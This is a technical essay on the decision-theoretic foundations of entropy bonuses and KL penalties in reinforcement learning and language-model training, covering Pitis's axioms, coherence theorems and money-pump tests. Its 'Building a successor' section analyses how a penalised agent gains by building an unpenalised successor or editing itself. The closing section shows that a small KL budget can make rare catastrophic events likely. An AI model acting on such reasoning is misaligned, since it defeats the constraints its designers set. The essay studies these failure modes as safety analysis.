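- Policy monotonicity: an action with a higher value has a higher probability.
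- Value monotonicity: raising an action's value never lowers the value of the menu.

The theorem covers environments with finitely many states, at least three actions and discount factors below 1. Given expected utility over plans, dynamic consistency and the connecting assumption, the agent satisfies the axioms for choice nodes if and only if, for some β above zero:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/β)

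π maximises E[Q(s,a)] + β·H(π) in every state

V(s) = β·log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/β), with Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a)·E[V(s′)]

The first line is the softmax policy, which is the tilted policy for a uniform reference. In the second, the agent maximises expected value plus an entropy bonus. The third is the soft Bellman equation, the recursion for soft values with that bonus in place of the KL penalty.

### Why the proof needs three actions

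The proof begins with the policy. Let ψ(d) be the ratio of two actions' probabilities when their values differ by d. If the first of three actions beats the second by d₁ and the second beats the third by d₂, multiplying the two ratios must give the ratio of the first to the third:

ψ(d₁)·ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂).

The only increasing functions with this property are exponentials, which gives the softmax policy.

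With only two outputs, the axioms allow rules other than softmax. For example, an agent could set the probability of A to the chance that a standard normal variable falls below A's value minus B's. In the A/B case this gives 0.841 instead of 0.731. With three outputs valued 2, 1 and 0, the normal rule becomes inconsistent. It makes each output 5.3 times as likely as the next one down, so the best should be 28 times as likely as the worst, but applying the rule directly to those two gives a ratio of 43. Softmax gives 7.4 either way. The axioms therefore imply 0.731 in the A/B case only if the same rule also governs larger menus.

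The next step finds the value of a menu. Value IIA and monotonicity imply that one function f(p) gives the value lost by removing any action that has probability p. Removing each action in turn from a menu of two gives

f(p) − f(1−p) = β·log(p/(1−p)).

Many functions satisfy this equation. One candidate gives the A/B menu a value of 1.313 at β = 1, and adding p(1−p) to that candidate gives 1.510. A third action narrows the field, because one can build a three-action menu by adding actions 2 and 3 in either order, and the total must come out the same:

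f(π₂/(1−π₃)) + f(π₃) = f(π₃/(1−π₂)) + f(π₂).

The only solution of both equations is f(p) = −β·log(1−p). To prove this, Pitis considers the difference between f and this formula. The difference is continuous and equals zero at p = 0. If it had a positive maximum at some p₀, the three-action equation would force it to have the same value at p₀(1−p₀), then at a still smaller probability, and so on towards zero. By continuity, the difference would then be positive at p = 0, which is a contradiction. The same argument rules out a negative minimum.

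Adding up these contributions one action at a time gives V = β·log Σ exp(q/β). For the A/B menu, V is 1.313, the sum of an average reward of 0.731 and an entropy of 0.582. Removing B would lower V by 0.313, and removing A would lower it by 1.313. The last step is to substitute this formula into the relation between a state's value and its successors' values, which gives the soft Bellman equation.

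### What the axioms assume

Policy monotonicity already requires an agent to randomise, so the theorem does not show that a rational agent should. Pitis calls this axiom a minimal rationality condition, but an expected-utility maximiser with a unique best action and two unequal inferior ones violates it by giving both inferior actions probability zero, even if one is much better than the other.

Value IIA determines the size of the bonus, and Pitis describes it as a strong assumption on which much of the result depends. Ordinary averaging violates it. If a menu's value is the average of equally good actions, removing one leaves that value unchanged, whether the action's probability was one half in a menu of two or one third in a menu of three. Pitis says that, given the other assumptions, Value IIA is equivalent to requiring that a small increase in an action's value raise the menu's value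 by that increase times the action's probability. This is a natural link between choosing and valuing, but it describes the soft value rather than giving a reason to adopt it.

Policy IIA lets a designer add or remove actions without changing the odds between the rest. Pitis tested this property on a family of entropy bonuses, holding two actions' values fixed and drawing the other values at random. Only Shannon entropy, the kind used here, kept the odds between the two actions constant.

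But an agent that randomises as a sensible response to its uncertainty can break the axiom. Pitis gives an example with Thompson sampling. Action a is worth 2 or 5, b is worth 0 or 4, and all four combinations are equally likely. With only these two available, a is best in three of the four cases, so the agent chooses it three times as often as b. Adding an action worth exactly 3 lowers the ratio to two, because the new action is best when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0.

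Near-duplicates cause a different problem. In another of Pitis's examples, a language model chooses among eleven equally good responses, ten of which are paraphrases. The softmax policy gives the paraphrases 91% of the probability and the one distinct response 9%. The entropy bonus also grows with the number of paraphrases. At β = 1, it adds 0.693 to the value of having two distinct responses and 2.398 to the value of having all eleven, although the user gains nothing from the nine extra wordings. Pitis proposes grouping similar responses so that paraphrases take probability mainly from one another.

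With a KL penalty, the paraphrases keep whatever share the reference gives them, which is again 91% if it treats all eleven responses alike.

### The value of being the one who chooses

Pitis interprets the entropy bonus as an option premium, the extra value of choosing an outcome over having it imposed. If the environment imposes A with probability 0.731, the agent gets an average of 0.731. If the agent chooses A with the same probability, the value is 1.313. Pitis argues that an agent should weakly prefer to be the source of the randomness because it can still change its mind. An agent that is still learning could act on its latest estimates, while the odds of an imposed lottery would not depend on them.

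This is a good reason to value choice when new information may arrive, but an expected-utility maximiser already counts that benefit, since better-informed choices bring more reward. In the A/B case, the agent knows both rewards and nothing will change. The entropy bonus is also largest when all the options are equally good, which is when the agent would gain nothing by changing its mind.

The bonus can even overwhelm the rewards if some actions make the future count for more. In Pitis's example, a safe action gives a reward of 10 and halves the value of the future, while a risky action gives a reward of −25 and doubles it. Always taking the safe action is best and has a value of 20. The softmax agent gives the risky action some probability, and for β above about 2.6 its soft value has no finite solution. An additional axiom rules out such cases by requiring that the far future eventually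 stop mattering.

Pitis acknowledges that the axioms "do not explain why choice itself is valuable" and assumes that it is. One suggestion for future work is to treat the agent as an ordinary maximiser with noisy estimates. If each action's estimated value contains an independent error with a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer upper tail, then picking the highest estimate produces the softmax policy. The average of the highest estimate equals the soft value, apart from a constant. On this account the agent has no preference for mixing, and the probabilities describe its errors. But the soft value then overstates what the agent will get. An agent that chooses between A and B this way expects 1.313 but receives 0.731 on average.

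### From an entropy bonus to a KL penalty

Pitis proves the theorem only for the entropy bonus. For a KL penalty, the paper gives the formula that a corresponding axiom would have to produce:

log(π(a)/π(b)) = (q_a − q_b)/β + log(π0(a)/π0(b)).

This is a case of a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The agent chooses each option with a probability proportional to its weight, which here is π0(a)·exp(q_a/β).

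Unless the reference is uniform, the penalised agent violates both policy axioms as Pitis states them. For example, if the reference rarely emits A, the agent can choose B more often even though A has the higher reward. The axioms hold again if we replace the reward r with r + β·log π0, because the KL penalty then reduces to an entropy bonus. The theorem's formulas therefore extend to the KL case, but only if a plan's utility depends on how likely the reference was to follow it. The axioms allow any reward function, so they are no reason to accept or reject this one.

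Comparing menus raises a further difficulty, because someone must decide what the reference does when an option disappears. If the environment removes B, the reference cannot emit B either, and one can rescale its remaining probabilities to add up to one. If the agent merely decides never to emit B, the original reference still applies. The two conventions give different values to the menu that contains only A:

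| Menu | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, reference rescaled | KL penalty, original reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.313 | 0.620 | 0.620 |
| A only | 1 | 1 | 0.307 |
| B only | 0 | 0 | −0.693 |

With the original reference, removing B lowers the menu's value by 0.313, as it does under the entropy bonus, and Value IIA holds. But a forced A then has a value of only 0.307, although the agent had no choice. With a rescaled reference, a forced A has its full value of 1, but removing B now raises the menu's value, contrary to Pitis's principle that options never have negative value. Value IIA also fails. Pitis notes this second failure for a learning method called mellowmax, whose value formula takes the logarithm of a mean where the soft Bellman equation takes the logarithm of a sum. The rescaled column uses the mellowmax formula when the reference is uniform.

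The option premium changes sign when a KL penalty replaces the entropy bonus. The KL-penalised agent values a 0.731 chance of A at 0.731 when the environment imposes it, but at 0.620 when the agent chooses that probability itself. With a uniform reference, the entropy bonus and the KL penalty differ by a constant, β·log n for a menu of n actions. This constant affects the choice between menus of different sizes, and it can give a penalised agent a reason to give up reward for a smaller menu.

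Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015) study this constant in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*. Their agents receive a bonus equal to the entropy minus κ·log n, where κ measures how much they dislike large menus. At κ = 0 this is the entropy bonus, and at κ = 1 it is a KL penalty with a uniform reference. The value of κ doesn't affect choices in a one-off decision. With several periods, an agent with κ = 0 always wants more options, while one with κ = 1 wants a new option only if it would choose that option more often than a uniform draw would. It would not want B, which it would choose with probability 0.269, compared with one half under a uniform draw.

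The two agents also differ over when to choose. Suppose the reward from A or B arrives next period and counts for half as much today. The KL-penalised agent would wait, because waiting postpones the penalty. It values choosing next period at 0.310 and choosing today at 0.281. The agent with an entropy bonus would choose today, which it values at 0.974, compared with 0.657 for choosing next period.

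Fudenberg and Strzalecki also give axioms for the case κ = 1. Under the distinctive one, average recursivity, the agent prefers the menu whose options would have the higher average probability of being chosen if it faced the options from both menus together. That average is 0.731 for "A only" and 0.5 for "A and B", so the agent prefers "A only". These axioms come closer than Pitis's theorem to a foundation for the KL penalty, though only with a uniform reference. Their motive is also different, since Fudenberg and Strzalecki suggest that picking well takes attention, so an agent may be better off without poor options that it might choose by mistake.

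### Agents that want to randomise

Some economists model a preference for randomising without separating chance from choice. Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, consider agents that maximise

Σ [u(x)·π(x) − c(π(x))],

where c is a convex cost function. They show that an agent's choice probabilities fit this form exactly when they contain no cycles of a certain kind. One consequence is that if the agent chooses x more often than y from one menu, it does so from every menu that contains both. Choosing c(p) = β·p·log p gives the softmax policy.

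The penalised agent fits this model with the adjusted reward as u, provided the reference keeps the same odds between any two outputs in every menu. Its choice frequencies then reveal a stable ranking of outputs by adjusted reward. This is a limited kind of preference, because it does not extend to an expected-utility ranking of lotteries over outputs. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that one-off choices also cannot show whether an agent likes larger menus.

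They also offer a motive for mixing. Suppose the agent is unsure of its own utilities and guards against an opponent who sees its probabilities and adds an amount to each output's utility. The opponent wants the agent to do badly but finds small additions costly, so it makes the largest ones to outputs that the agent rarely chooses. In the A/B case with the entropy form of the cost, the additions are 0.313 for A and 1.313 for B. Both outputs end up worth 1.313, so the agent gains nothing by changing its probabilities. People may randomise for similar reasons. Fudenberg and colleagues cite an experiment in which most subjects gave different answers when asked the same question several times in a row, knowing that it would be repeated. Many explained that they did not know which option was best. But guarding against the worst case in this way departs from expected utility.

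*Deliberately Stochastic* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues, 2019) starts from preferences over lotteries. The agent picks the mixture of available options that gives the best final distribution, and does not value randomising for its own sake. The model implies violations of regularity, the principle that removing an option never makes another less likely to be chosen, unless the agent randomises only when indifferent.

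An addition to the A/B case shows why. Suppose an agent uses J to score the final distribution over A and B, and can also use a device that emits A with probability 0.731 and B otherwise, for a fee of 0.01. With all three options available, the agent ignores the device and chooses A directly with probability 0.731. If B is removed, the agent uses the device 97% of the time and chooses A directly the other 3%, because A was attractive mainly when the agent could combine it with B.

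An agent whose penalty applies to its actions instead treats the device as a third action worth 0.721, because the device's randomness belongs to the environment and incurs no penalty. With a uniform reference, it chooses A with probability 0.47 when all three options are available and 0.57 when B is removed, which is consistent with regularity. Training a language model also applies the penalty to the model's own token probabilities. The model Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues propose therefore does not describe a penalised agent that can leave the randomising to the environment, because in their model only the final distribution matters, while the penalty also depends on whether the agent or the environment produced it.

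### Whether the agent is inside expected-utility theory

Restricting independence to the environment's lotteries removes the contradiction, but it would do so for almost any agent. Pitis's axioms for plans do not specify the value of randomising, so they are also consistent with an agent that hates to randomise, or with one that wants the probability of A to be as close as possible to 0.37. The axioms for choice nodes, which are not part of expected-utility theory, exclude such agents. Pitis acknowledges that much depends on the restriction, calling it the paper's central modelling choice.

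The restriction also needs its own defence, because someone who cares only about which output appears has no reason to distinguish an imposed 0.731 chance of A from a chosen one. The penalised agent values the imposed chance at 0.731 and the chosen one at 0.620, so it is not maximising expected utility over outputs. It does maximise expected utility over situations, if being left to choose counts as a situation with its own value. This account is more informative than attaching a policy to every outcome, because we can use the environment's lotteries to measure that value, as the indifference at 0.620 showed, and can predict how the agent will respond to such lotteries. A separate rule still determines how the agent values its own choices, and Pitis's theorem describes that rule precisely for the entropy bonus.

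Broome's question about when two outcomes really differ therefore narrows to why it should matter to an agent whether it chose an outcome or had it imposed. Pitis answers that choosing gives flexibility, which would make it a benefit, while Fudenberg and Strzalecki answer that avoiding mistakes takes effort, which would make choosing a burden. Under a KL penalty with a rescaled reference, choosing is a burden, so flexibility cannot justify the penalty. Effort is also a weak justification when the agent is a trained language model, because departing from the reference takes no extra computation.

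## Testing for money pumps and other sure losses

A coherence argument requires a series of choices in which the agent gives something up and gets nothing in return, but it doesn't require settling whether choosing is a benefit or a burden. It is easy to find a series in which a KL-penalised agent gives up reward, but much harder to find one in which it does worse by its own objective, reward minus penalty, unless it changes how it applies the penalty along the way.

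### What coherence theorems establish

Suppose someone prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. They pay a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom. They end up with the original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky (2017) uses this example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* to introduce the general claim behind coherence arguments.

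Yudkowsky adapts the Allais paradox to show how violating independence can lead to a sure loss. Many people prefer a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. Suppose a coin toss determines whether they play, and a switch, initially set to $1 million, determines which prize they play for. Before the toss, they pay a penny to set the switch to $5 million. If they win the toss, they pay another penny to set it back, so they have spent two pennies to return to the original setting.

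Yudkowsky also considers people who say they value certainty itself, and concludes that they must be giving up something else they want. A KL penalty likewise attaches value to probabilities. In the A/B case, the agent gives up 0.269 expected reward to stay closer to the reference policy.

Yudkowsky calls these examples intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs, and none of the theorems usually cited establishes the whole claim. Neither the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem nor Savage's version, which derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences, has a premise about dominated strategies. Dutch-book arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief rather than its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, a rule for acting on observations avoids domination only if it maximises expected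 utility for some assignment of probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes that the agent can already rank the results in each circumstance completely and transitively.

Some writers on AI safety conclude that no theorem links dominated strategies to all the axioms of expected utility. They think the case for expected utility rests on money-pump arguments, whose premises one can deny. Critics think this defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly. They would count any result showing that an agent must be coherent in some way if it avoids some kind of self-defeating behaviour, and they suggest using money pumps to supply the premises that Wald's theorem lacks.

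Much of this dispute concerns completeness. An agent with no preference between X and Y might swap X for Y, and then Y for X minus a dollar. It can avoid this by never taking an option that it likes less than one it has already turned down. Following this rule never requires it to choose against a preference. One critic replies that an agent with this rule will eventually act as if its preferences were complete.

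The penalised objective J ranks all policies because it gives each one a score, so that dispute does not apply to it. The relevant question for a penalised agent is whether violating independence leads to losses.

### Independence in decision trees

A decision tree shows the agent's choices and the environment's chance events in the order in which they happen. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, sets out an argument about such trees that the economist Peter Hammond published in 1988. It has three main premises:

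- Only consequences matter. If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both.
- An acceptable choice depends only on the part of the tree that still lies ahead.
- The agent has acceptable choices in every possible finite tree.

Behaviour meets these conditions if and only if it maximises rankings that are complete and transitive and that satisfy independence and a version of the sure-thing principle. This principle lets an agent ignore the states in which its options give the same result. With continuity added, the behaviour maximises expected utility. A later paper by Hammond derives the same axioms from the aim of avoiding regrettable consequences.

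Which premise a penalised agent rejects depends on how it applies the penalty. A per-step penalty applies anew at each choice, based on the agent's own probabilities there, while an overall penalty applies once, to the distribution of final outputs, regardless of where the randomness comes from.

An agent with a per-step penalty can violate the premise that only consequences matter. In the earlier left/right example, it reached A, B or the sure 0.7 with probabilities 0.351, 0.129 and 0.520. If the same three options appear in a single menu, with a reference probability of one third each, the probabilities become 0.474, 0.174 and 0.351. The achievable consequences are the same, but the reference probabilities have changed with the shape of the tree.

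An agent with an overall penalty can ignore the shape of the decision tree, because it picks the best achievable distribution of outputs. But to carry out its plan, it must consider branches it can no longer reach, which violates Hammond's premise that an agent looks only ahead.

Machina (1989) defends agents of this second kind in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*. As Gul and Lantto (1990) explain in *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice*, Machina argues that the premise about looking only ahead is a dynamic form of the independence axiom. People who reject the axiom therefore have no reason to accept the premise. To them, a risk that they ran but that did not materialise is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", but not therefore irrelevant to what they should do next.

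Gul and Lantto look for weaker premises that such people might accept. One is that an agent can plan for each branch separately. If "drive in rain, cycle in sun" and "take the bus in rain, walk in sun" are both optimal, then "drive in rain, walk in sun" should be optimal too. They show that for agents whose preferences are continuous and respect stochastic dominance, this premise is equivalent to betweenness. Betweenness says that an agent who is indifferent between two lotteries is also indifferent between either one and any mixture of them.

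An overall penalty conflicts with even this weaker premise. Suppose A and B have equal reward and equal reference probability, and rain and sun are equally likely. "A in rain, B in sun" and "B in rain, A in sun" both reproduce the reference distribution, so both are optimal. "A in rain, A in sun" always produces A, so it scores 0.693β less.

The penalised agent also fails the stochastic dominance condition, which requires it to prefer any shift of probability from a worse prize to a better one. In the original A/B case, it prefers a 0.731 chance of A to getting A for certain. Allais preferences can meet this condition, so defences of those preferences do not automatically extend to a KL penalty.

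Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, constructs a pump against violators of independence, and it works on some penalised agents. Consider an agent with an overall penalty and β = 1. The environment is about to toss a fair coin and will emit A on heads and B on tails. This arrangement reproduces the reference and scores 0.5. An exploiter then makes two offers:

1. Before the toss, the agent can pay 0.1 to lock the arrangement in.
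2. If it declines and the coin lands heads, it can replace the certain A with a second fair toss between A and B.

After heads, an agent that looks only ahead would take the second offer, because a certain A scores 0.307 and a fair toss scores 0.5. Before the first toss, it can predict that if it declines to pay, A will have an overall probability of one quarter, for a score of 0.119. Paying gives 0.4, so it pays. But it could have kept the original arrangement for nothing by declining both offers. Compared with doing that, it loses 0.1 in reward however the coin lands, and its score on its own objective is also 0.1 lower.

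Gustafsson's argument needs several premises besides the assumption that the agent looks ahead. He assumes that a rational agent which knows the whole tree does not pay for what it could keep by walking away. He also assumes Decision-Tree Separability, which holds that the parts of the tree an agent can no longer reach do not affect what it is rational to do. The argument further requires that a small enough fee will not reverse a strict preference, and that preferences which would force an irrational choice in one possible situation are irrational in all of them. Given this last premise, an agent's preferences can be irrational even if it will probably never meet an exploiter.

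The money pump fails against an agent with a per-step penalty. Ignoring any penalty for answering the offers, the agent values the original arrangement at −0.193 and the one with the second toss at −0.097, as calculated earlier for mixtures made by the environment. It prefers the second toss both before and after heads, so it has no reason to pay to prevent that toss.

An agent with an overall penalty can also escape by remembering the tails branch. After heads, it would see that emitting A keeps the overall probability at one half, and would decline the second offer. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a related objection to the usual pump for cyclic preferences, in which the agent treats each trade as if it were the last. In Gustafsson's independence pump, the agent avoids that mistake and pays because it looks ahead, but the pump still works only if the agent disregards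 the branch that did not happen.

Gustafsson argues against this escape. If the agent keeps to a plan that it would now prefer to abandon, it acts against its own preferences. If adopting the plan changes its preferences, the original ones still look faulty. If it includes the history in its description of the outcomes, it cares about something that can no longer make a difference, much like a sunk cost. The penalised agent can use Machina's reply only if the probability of a branch that did not happen gives it a reason to act. Whether it does is Broome's question about redescribing outcomes, applied to a new case.

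### Two ways to count a loss

Thoma (2018), in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability*, traces much of the disagreement to what an agent's ends are. An agent might value prospects, which assign outcomes to the possible states of the world, in their own right or only as a means to good outcomes.

If an agent values prospects as ends, it may have accepted an apparent loss to get a prospect it wanted, and an observer cannot call the choice irrational. If it values only outcomes as ends, the loss is a real failure. But in that case its attitudes to prospects are only means to good outcomes, and it can set them aside whenever following them would cause a loss. Thoma concludes that the argument from dynamic choice fails either way.

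The corresponding question here is whether to count reward alone or reward minus the penalty. *On The Independence Axiom* supports including the penalty, arguing that an agent that violates the independence axiom can still have a well-defined ranking and choose consistently. The case for counting reward alone is that developers specify what they want through the reward, and that an exploiter can take reward away but cannot collect a penalty.

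Judged by reward alone, the penalised agent loses even without an exploiter, because it already passes up a sure A. Thoma's solution for agents who value only outcomes also helps less here, because an agent that ignored the penalty whenever it reduced reward would always ignore it.

### Swapping after the draw

Suppose the agent in the A/B case draws its output, sees the result, and may then replace B with A for a fee of 0.2. Whether it makes the swap depends on what happens to the penalty after the draw.

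| Treatment of the penalty after drawing B | Probability that the final output is A | Expected reward after fees | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop it | 1 | 0.946 | 0.253 |
| Keep one overall penalty on final outputs | 0.731 | 0.731 | 0.620 |
| Charge a new penalty for the swap decision | 0.885 | 0.833 | 0.773 |
| No draw: choose A outright | 1 | 1 | 0.307 |

An agent that drops the penalty compares B, worth 0, with A at a net 0.8, and always pays to swap. It ends up with A every time but pays the fee in 27% of cases. This strategy is dominated in outcomes, since it never does better than choosing A outright and sometimes does worse by 0.2. By the original objective, it is also worse than choosing A outright (0.253 against 0.307) and much worse than never swapping (0.620). It fails by both standards because the agent uses one ranking before the draw and another after it, which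 is also why Yudkowsky's switch costs two pennies.

If such an agent can foresee that it will drop the penalty, it does best to choose A outright and score 0.307. It would therefore pay up to 0.313 in advance to make the swap unavailable, even though it could decline the swap when offered. Thoma discusses the same kind of loss for Frieda, an imaginary agent with Allais preferences who would pay to commit herself to a plan that she will later want to abandon. Thoma considers this the more promising way to show that such preferences are irrational.

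An agent that keeps an overall penalty refuses the swap. It already drew from the best distribution, and any swapping would add fees and move the final distribution away from that optimum, so refusing loses nothing by the agent's own objective. Always accepting such offers would be a different policy, with a larger penalty. Judged by reward, however, the agent is holding a B worth 0 and turning down a net gain of 0.8, which looks like a mistake to someone who arrives after the draw.

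With a new penalty for each decision, the agent plans for the offer from the start. Suppose the reference accepts half of all swaps. The agent plans to swap with probability 0.690 if it draws B, and it swaps with that same probability when the offer comes. The chance to swap raises the value of drawing B from 0 to 0.478, so the agent draws A at the first step with probability 0.628 instead of 0.731.

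In about 26% of runs, this agent gives up 0.2 for an A that it could have had for free, so choosing A outright would still earn more reward. The offer nevertheless improves the agent's score on its own objective, because two mild adjustments incur a smaller penalty than one large one. No alternative plan scores more than 0.773 on that objective.

### A thousand bad trades

Now suppose an exploiter offers 1,000 trades, one after another, and each would cost the agent 0.01 in reward. The agent knows this. The reference accepts or declines with equal probability, and β = 1. The per-step agent accepts each trade with probability

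1/(1 + exp(0.01)) = 0.4975,

so it accepts about 498 trades and loses about 5 in reward. The exact number varies, but the loss almost always falls between 4.5 and 5.5. This is the closest that a per-step agent comes to the familiar picture of a money pump, and it requires neither a cycle of preferences nor a change of mind.

The agent's objective, J, ranks the alternatives very differently. Declining a trade with certainty incurs a penalty of 0.693, so declining all 1,000 scores −693. The agent's actual policy scores −4.99, and no policy scores higher under J.

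The size of the loss depends mainly on the reference policy. Under the KL penalty, the agent's odds of accepting a losing trade are the reference's odds multiplied by exp(−loss/β). For a loss of 0.01 with β = 1, that factor is 0.990, so the agent is almost as likely as the reference to accept a small loss.

| Reference probability of accepting | Trades accepted out of 1,000 | Reward lost | Agent's own score | Score for declining every trade |
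|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 497.5 | 4.98 | −4.99 | −693 |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 0.099 | −0.100 | −10.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | −0.010 | −1.0 |

A smaller β also reduces the expected loss. With an even reference, it falls from 4.98 at β = 1 to 2.69 at β = 0.01 and 0.0005 at β = 0.001.

An exploiter who can set the loss per trade gains most by choosing about 1.28β rather than 0.01, since the agent accepts fewer trades as the loss grows. At that size, the agent accepts 22% of the trades and loses an average of 0.278β per offer, or 278 over 1,000 offers at β = 1. Declining every offer would still give the agent a lower score, −693 compared with −447.

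Someone who counts only reward will say that the agent hands over resources it could have kept by refusing, and that its low score for refusing is part of the fault. The defence is that the objective penalises departures from the reference, just as a tired person may let small overcharges go because checking every bill takes effort. This comparison is weak when departing from the reference uses no real resource, as the discussion of decision costs showed.

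The offers also leave the agent worse off by its own objective. It scores −4.99 with them and would score 0 without them, so it would gain by paying the exploiter 4 to go away. An expected-utility maximiser that could decline for free would pay nothing. The penalised agent is therefore vulnerable to a kind of extortion in which the exploiter threatens to give it decisions to make. If it pays, it ends up with 4 less in reward than if it had declined every offer.

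### Paying to change the menu

The same thing happens with a single menu. With a rescaled reference, the agent values A alone at 1 and the menu of A and B at 0.620. It would therefore pay up to 0.380 to have B removed, even though it could avoid B by choosing A.

If the fee is 0.3, the agent gets A and a net reward of 0.7. This is a certain loss of 0.3 compared with choosing A from the original menu. But the agent would have chosen A from that menu with probability 0.731, so its expected loss from paying is only 0.031. Paying raises its expected reward if the fee is below 0.269, and makes it better off by its own objective if the fee is below 0.380.

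One can see the payment as evidence of a defect, since the agent buys something it could have chosen without paying, or as a sensible response to a defect it cannot remove, like leaving a credit card at home before going shopping. People who pay for self-control usually have two conflicting preferences, one before the temptation and another during it. The penalised agent has a single objective throughout, in which getting A conflicts with keeping its probabilities near one half.

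An agent with an entropy bonus makes the opposite trade and would pay up to 0.313 to have B added. A seller could also offer it copies of A, which raise the bonus just as paraphrases do. An agent that starts with only A values a thousand copies at 6.9 in total. After buying them all for almost that much, it still emits A and gets a reward of 1, minus what it paid.

None of these trades forms a cycle. Each agent gives every menu a single value, so an agent that has paid 0.3 to remove B will take B back only if paid at least 0.380. An exploiter can charge the penalised agent to remove options, or the entropy-seeking agent to add them, but cannot profit by bringing either agent back to the menu it started with. The exploiter can, however, keep presenting new menus and charge for each.

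The result for the KL penalty also depends on whether the designer rescales the reference. If the designer keeps the original reference, the agent would pay to keep B. The designer can therefore switch the agent from being willing to pay for fewer options to being willing to pay for more, without changing any reward or what the agent does with the full menu.

### Building a successor

A per-step penalty applies to what the agent itself does. Suppose the agent can build a successor that maximises reward, and that no penalty applies to the successor's actions. Building it for certain incurs a single penalty of

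β·log(1/π0(build)),

which is 13.8β if the reference would build it one time in a million. This is an upper limit on the cost, because the agent may do better still by building with a probability below 1.

The benefit grows with the number of choices the successor will make. At β = 1, the agent values each future A/B choice at 0.620 if it makes the choice itself, and at 1 if the successor always emits A. Handing over each choice therefore adds 0.380, so building the successor for certain has a net benefit if the successor will make at least 37 choices.

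| Future A/B choices | Gain from handing them over | Probability that the agent builds the successor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.6 | 0.002 |
| 30 | 11.4 | 0.08 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.80 |
| 50 | 19.0 | 0.994 |

A successor that takes many steps to build incurs a larger penalty, because the relevant reference probability is that of the whole sequence. If the work takes 100 choices and the reference makes each one correctly half the time, the penalty is 69.3β, and the agent needs 183 future choices to make up for it. The larger penalty delays the result but does not change it, since the penalty is fixed and the benefit keeps growing. Discounting can prevent this result. With a discount factor of 0.9, all the future gains total only 3.4, and the agent would almost never build. With a factor of 0.99, they total 37.6, well above 13.8.

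Unlike the earlier tests, this one involves no loss to the agent by either standard, because reward and reward minus penalty both go up. The designer loses, because they wanted behaviour to stay close to the reference and now have a system that ignores it.

An expected-utility maximiser usually has a reason to give a successor its own utility function, because a successor with different goals would bring about outcomes the maximiser prefers less. The penalised agent has a reason to pass on its reward function but not the penalty. The same is true if it can edit itself, provided the edited system's actions no longer count as its own under the penalty. A per-step penalty is unstable in this sense, and the agent gains more from removing it when there are more future decisions.

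Gustafsson's remark about revised preferences suggests reading this as a sign that something may have been wrong with the agent's original preferences, since it does better by its own lights with different ones. But people often delegate without any such fault. Buying a calculator because arithmetic is tiring does not show that it was irrational to find it tiring. If the penalty stands for the real effort of deciding, it is efficient to hand decisions to a system that doesn't need that effort. But delegation defeats the penalty's purpose if the penalty stands for the designer's wish to keep behaviour familiar.

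Both alternatives considered earlier remove the incentive to hand choices to a successor that always emits A. With an overall penalty that also covers the successor's outputs, such a successor scores 0.307 per choice, so the agent would rather make the choices itself or build a successor that emits A with probability 0.731. But someone then has to decide which outputs count as the successor's and what the reference would have output instead. With an entropy bonus, the agent values making a choice itself above a sure A, so it would give up some reward to keep making its own choices.

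This kind of instability bears on a wider debate about whether advanced AI will come to maximise expected utility. Rohin Shah has observed that any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence depends on what a system actually prefers as well as on what it does. In Grace's example, an assistant wants its user to have both a good gym membership and money. It buys a membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 for morning classes, then takes a $1 discount to attend only in the evenings. If the assistant weighs money against membership inconsistently, it is wasting something it cares about and has a reason to change, even though an observer could invent a utility function that fits its choices.

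The thousand bad trades therefore give a penalised agent a reason to abandon the penalty if its preferences are over reward alone, but not if they are over J. In the second case, the prospect of an unpenalised successor gives it a reason to abandon the penalty.

An agent with a reason to change its preferences may not change them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) lists conditions for such a change. The agent must be able to detect the problem, face a realistic chance of a loss large enough to matter, treat that loss as a reason to become coherent, and be able to alter its own preferences. A model that writes one answer and then stops has no long series of future choices to hand over to a successor. In the A/B case, building a successor would gain it 0.380 for a single choice and incur a penalty of up to 13.8. But for a long-running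 agent that can write and launch other programs, whether the penalty lasts depends on the rule that decides whose actions it covers.

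## Checking what the penalty guarantees about consequences

Even a penalty that covers everything the agent does applies to probabilities, and a small change in probabilities can have large consequences. Suppose the reference policy causes some event once in a billion runs. The agent raises the event's probability to 1% and keeps everything else in its original proportions. The divergence is

0.01·log(0.01/10⁻⁹) + 0.99·log(0.99/(1 − 10⁻⁹)) = 0.161 − 0.010 = 0.151 nats.

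In the A/B case, emitting A with probability 0.731 instead of one half gives a divergence of 0.111. If the reference causes an odd greeting and a fatal accident equally rarely, raising the probability of either to 1% incurs the same penalty.

| Final probability of the event | Divergence if the reference probability is one in a billion | Divergence if it is one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.013 | 0 |
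| 0.01 | 0.151 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 1.747 | 0.367 |
| 0.5 | 9.668 | 2.761 |
| 1 | 20.723 | 6.908 |

The KL divergence needed to raise an event to a given probability grows only logarithmically with the event's rarity under the reference. If the event were another billion times rarer, 0.151 nats would still be enough to raise its probability to 0.43%.

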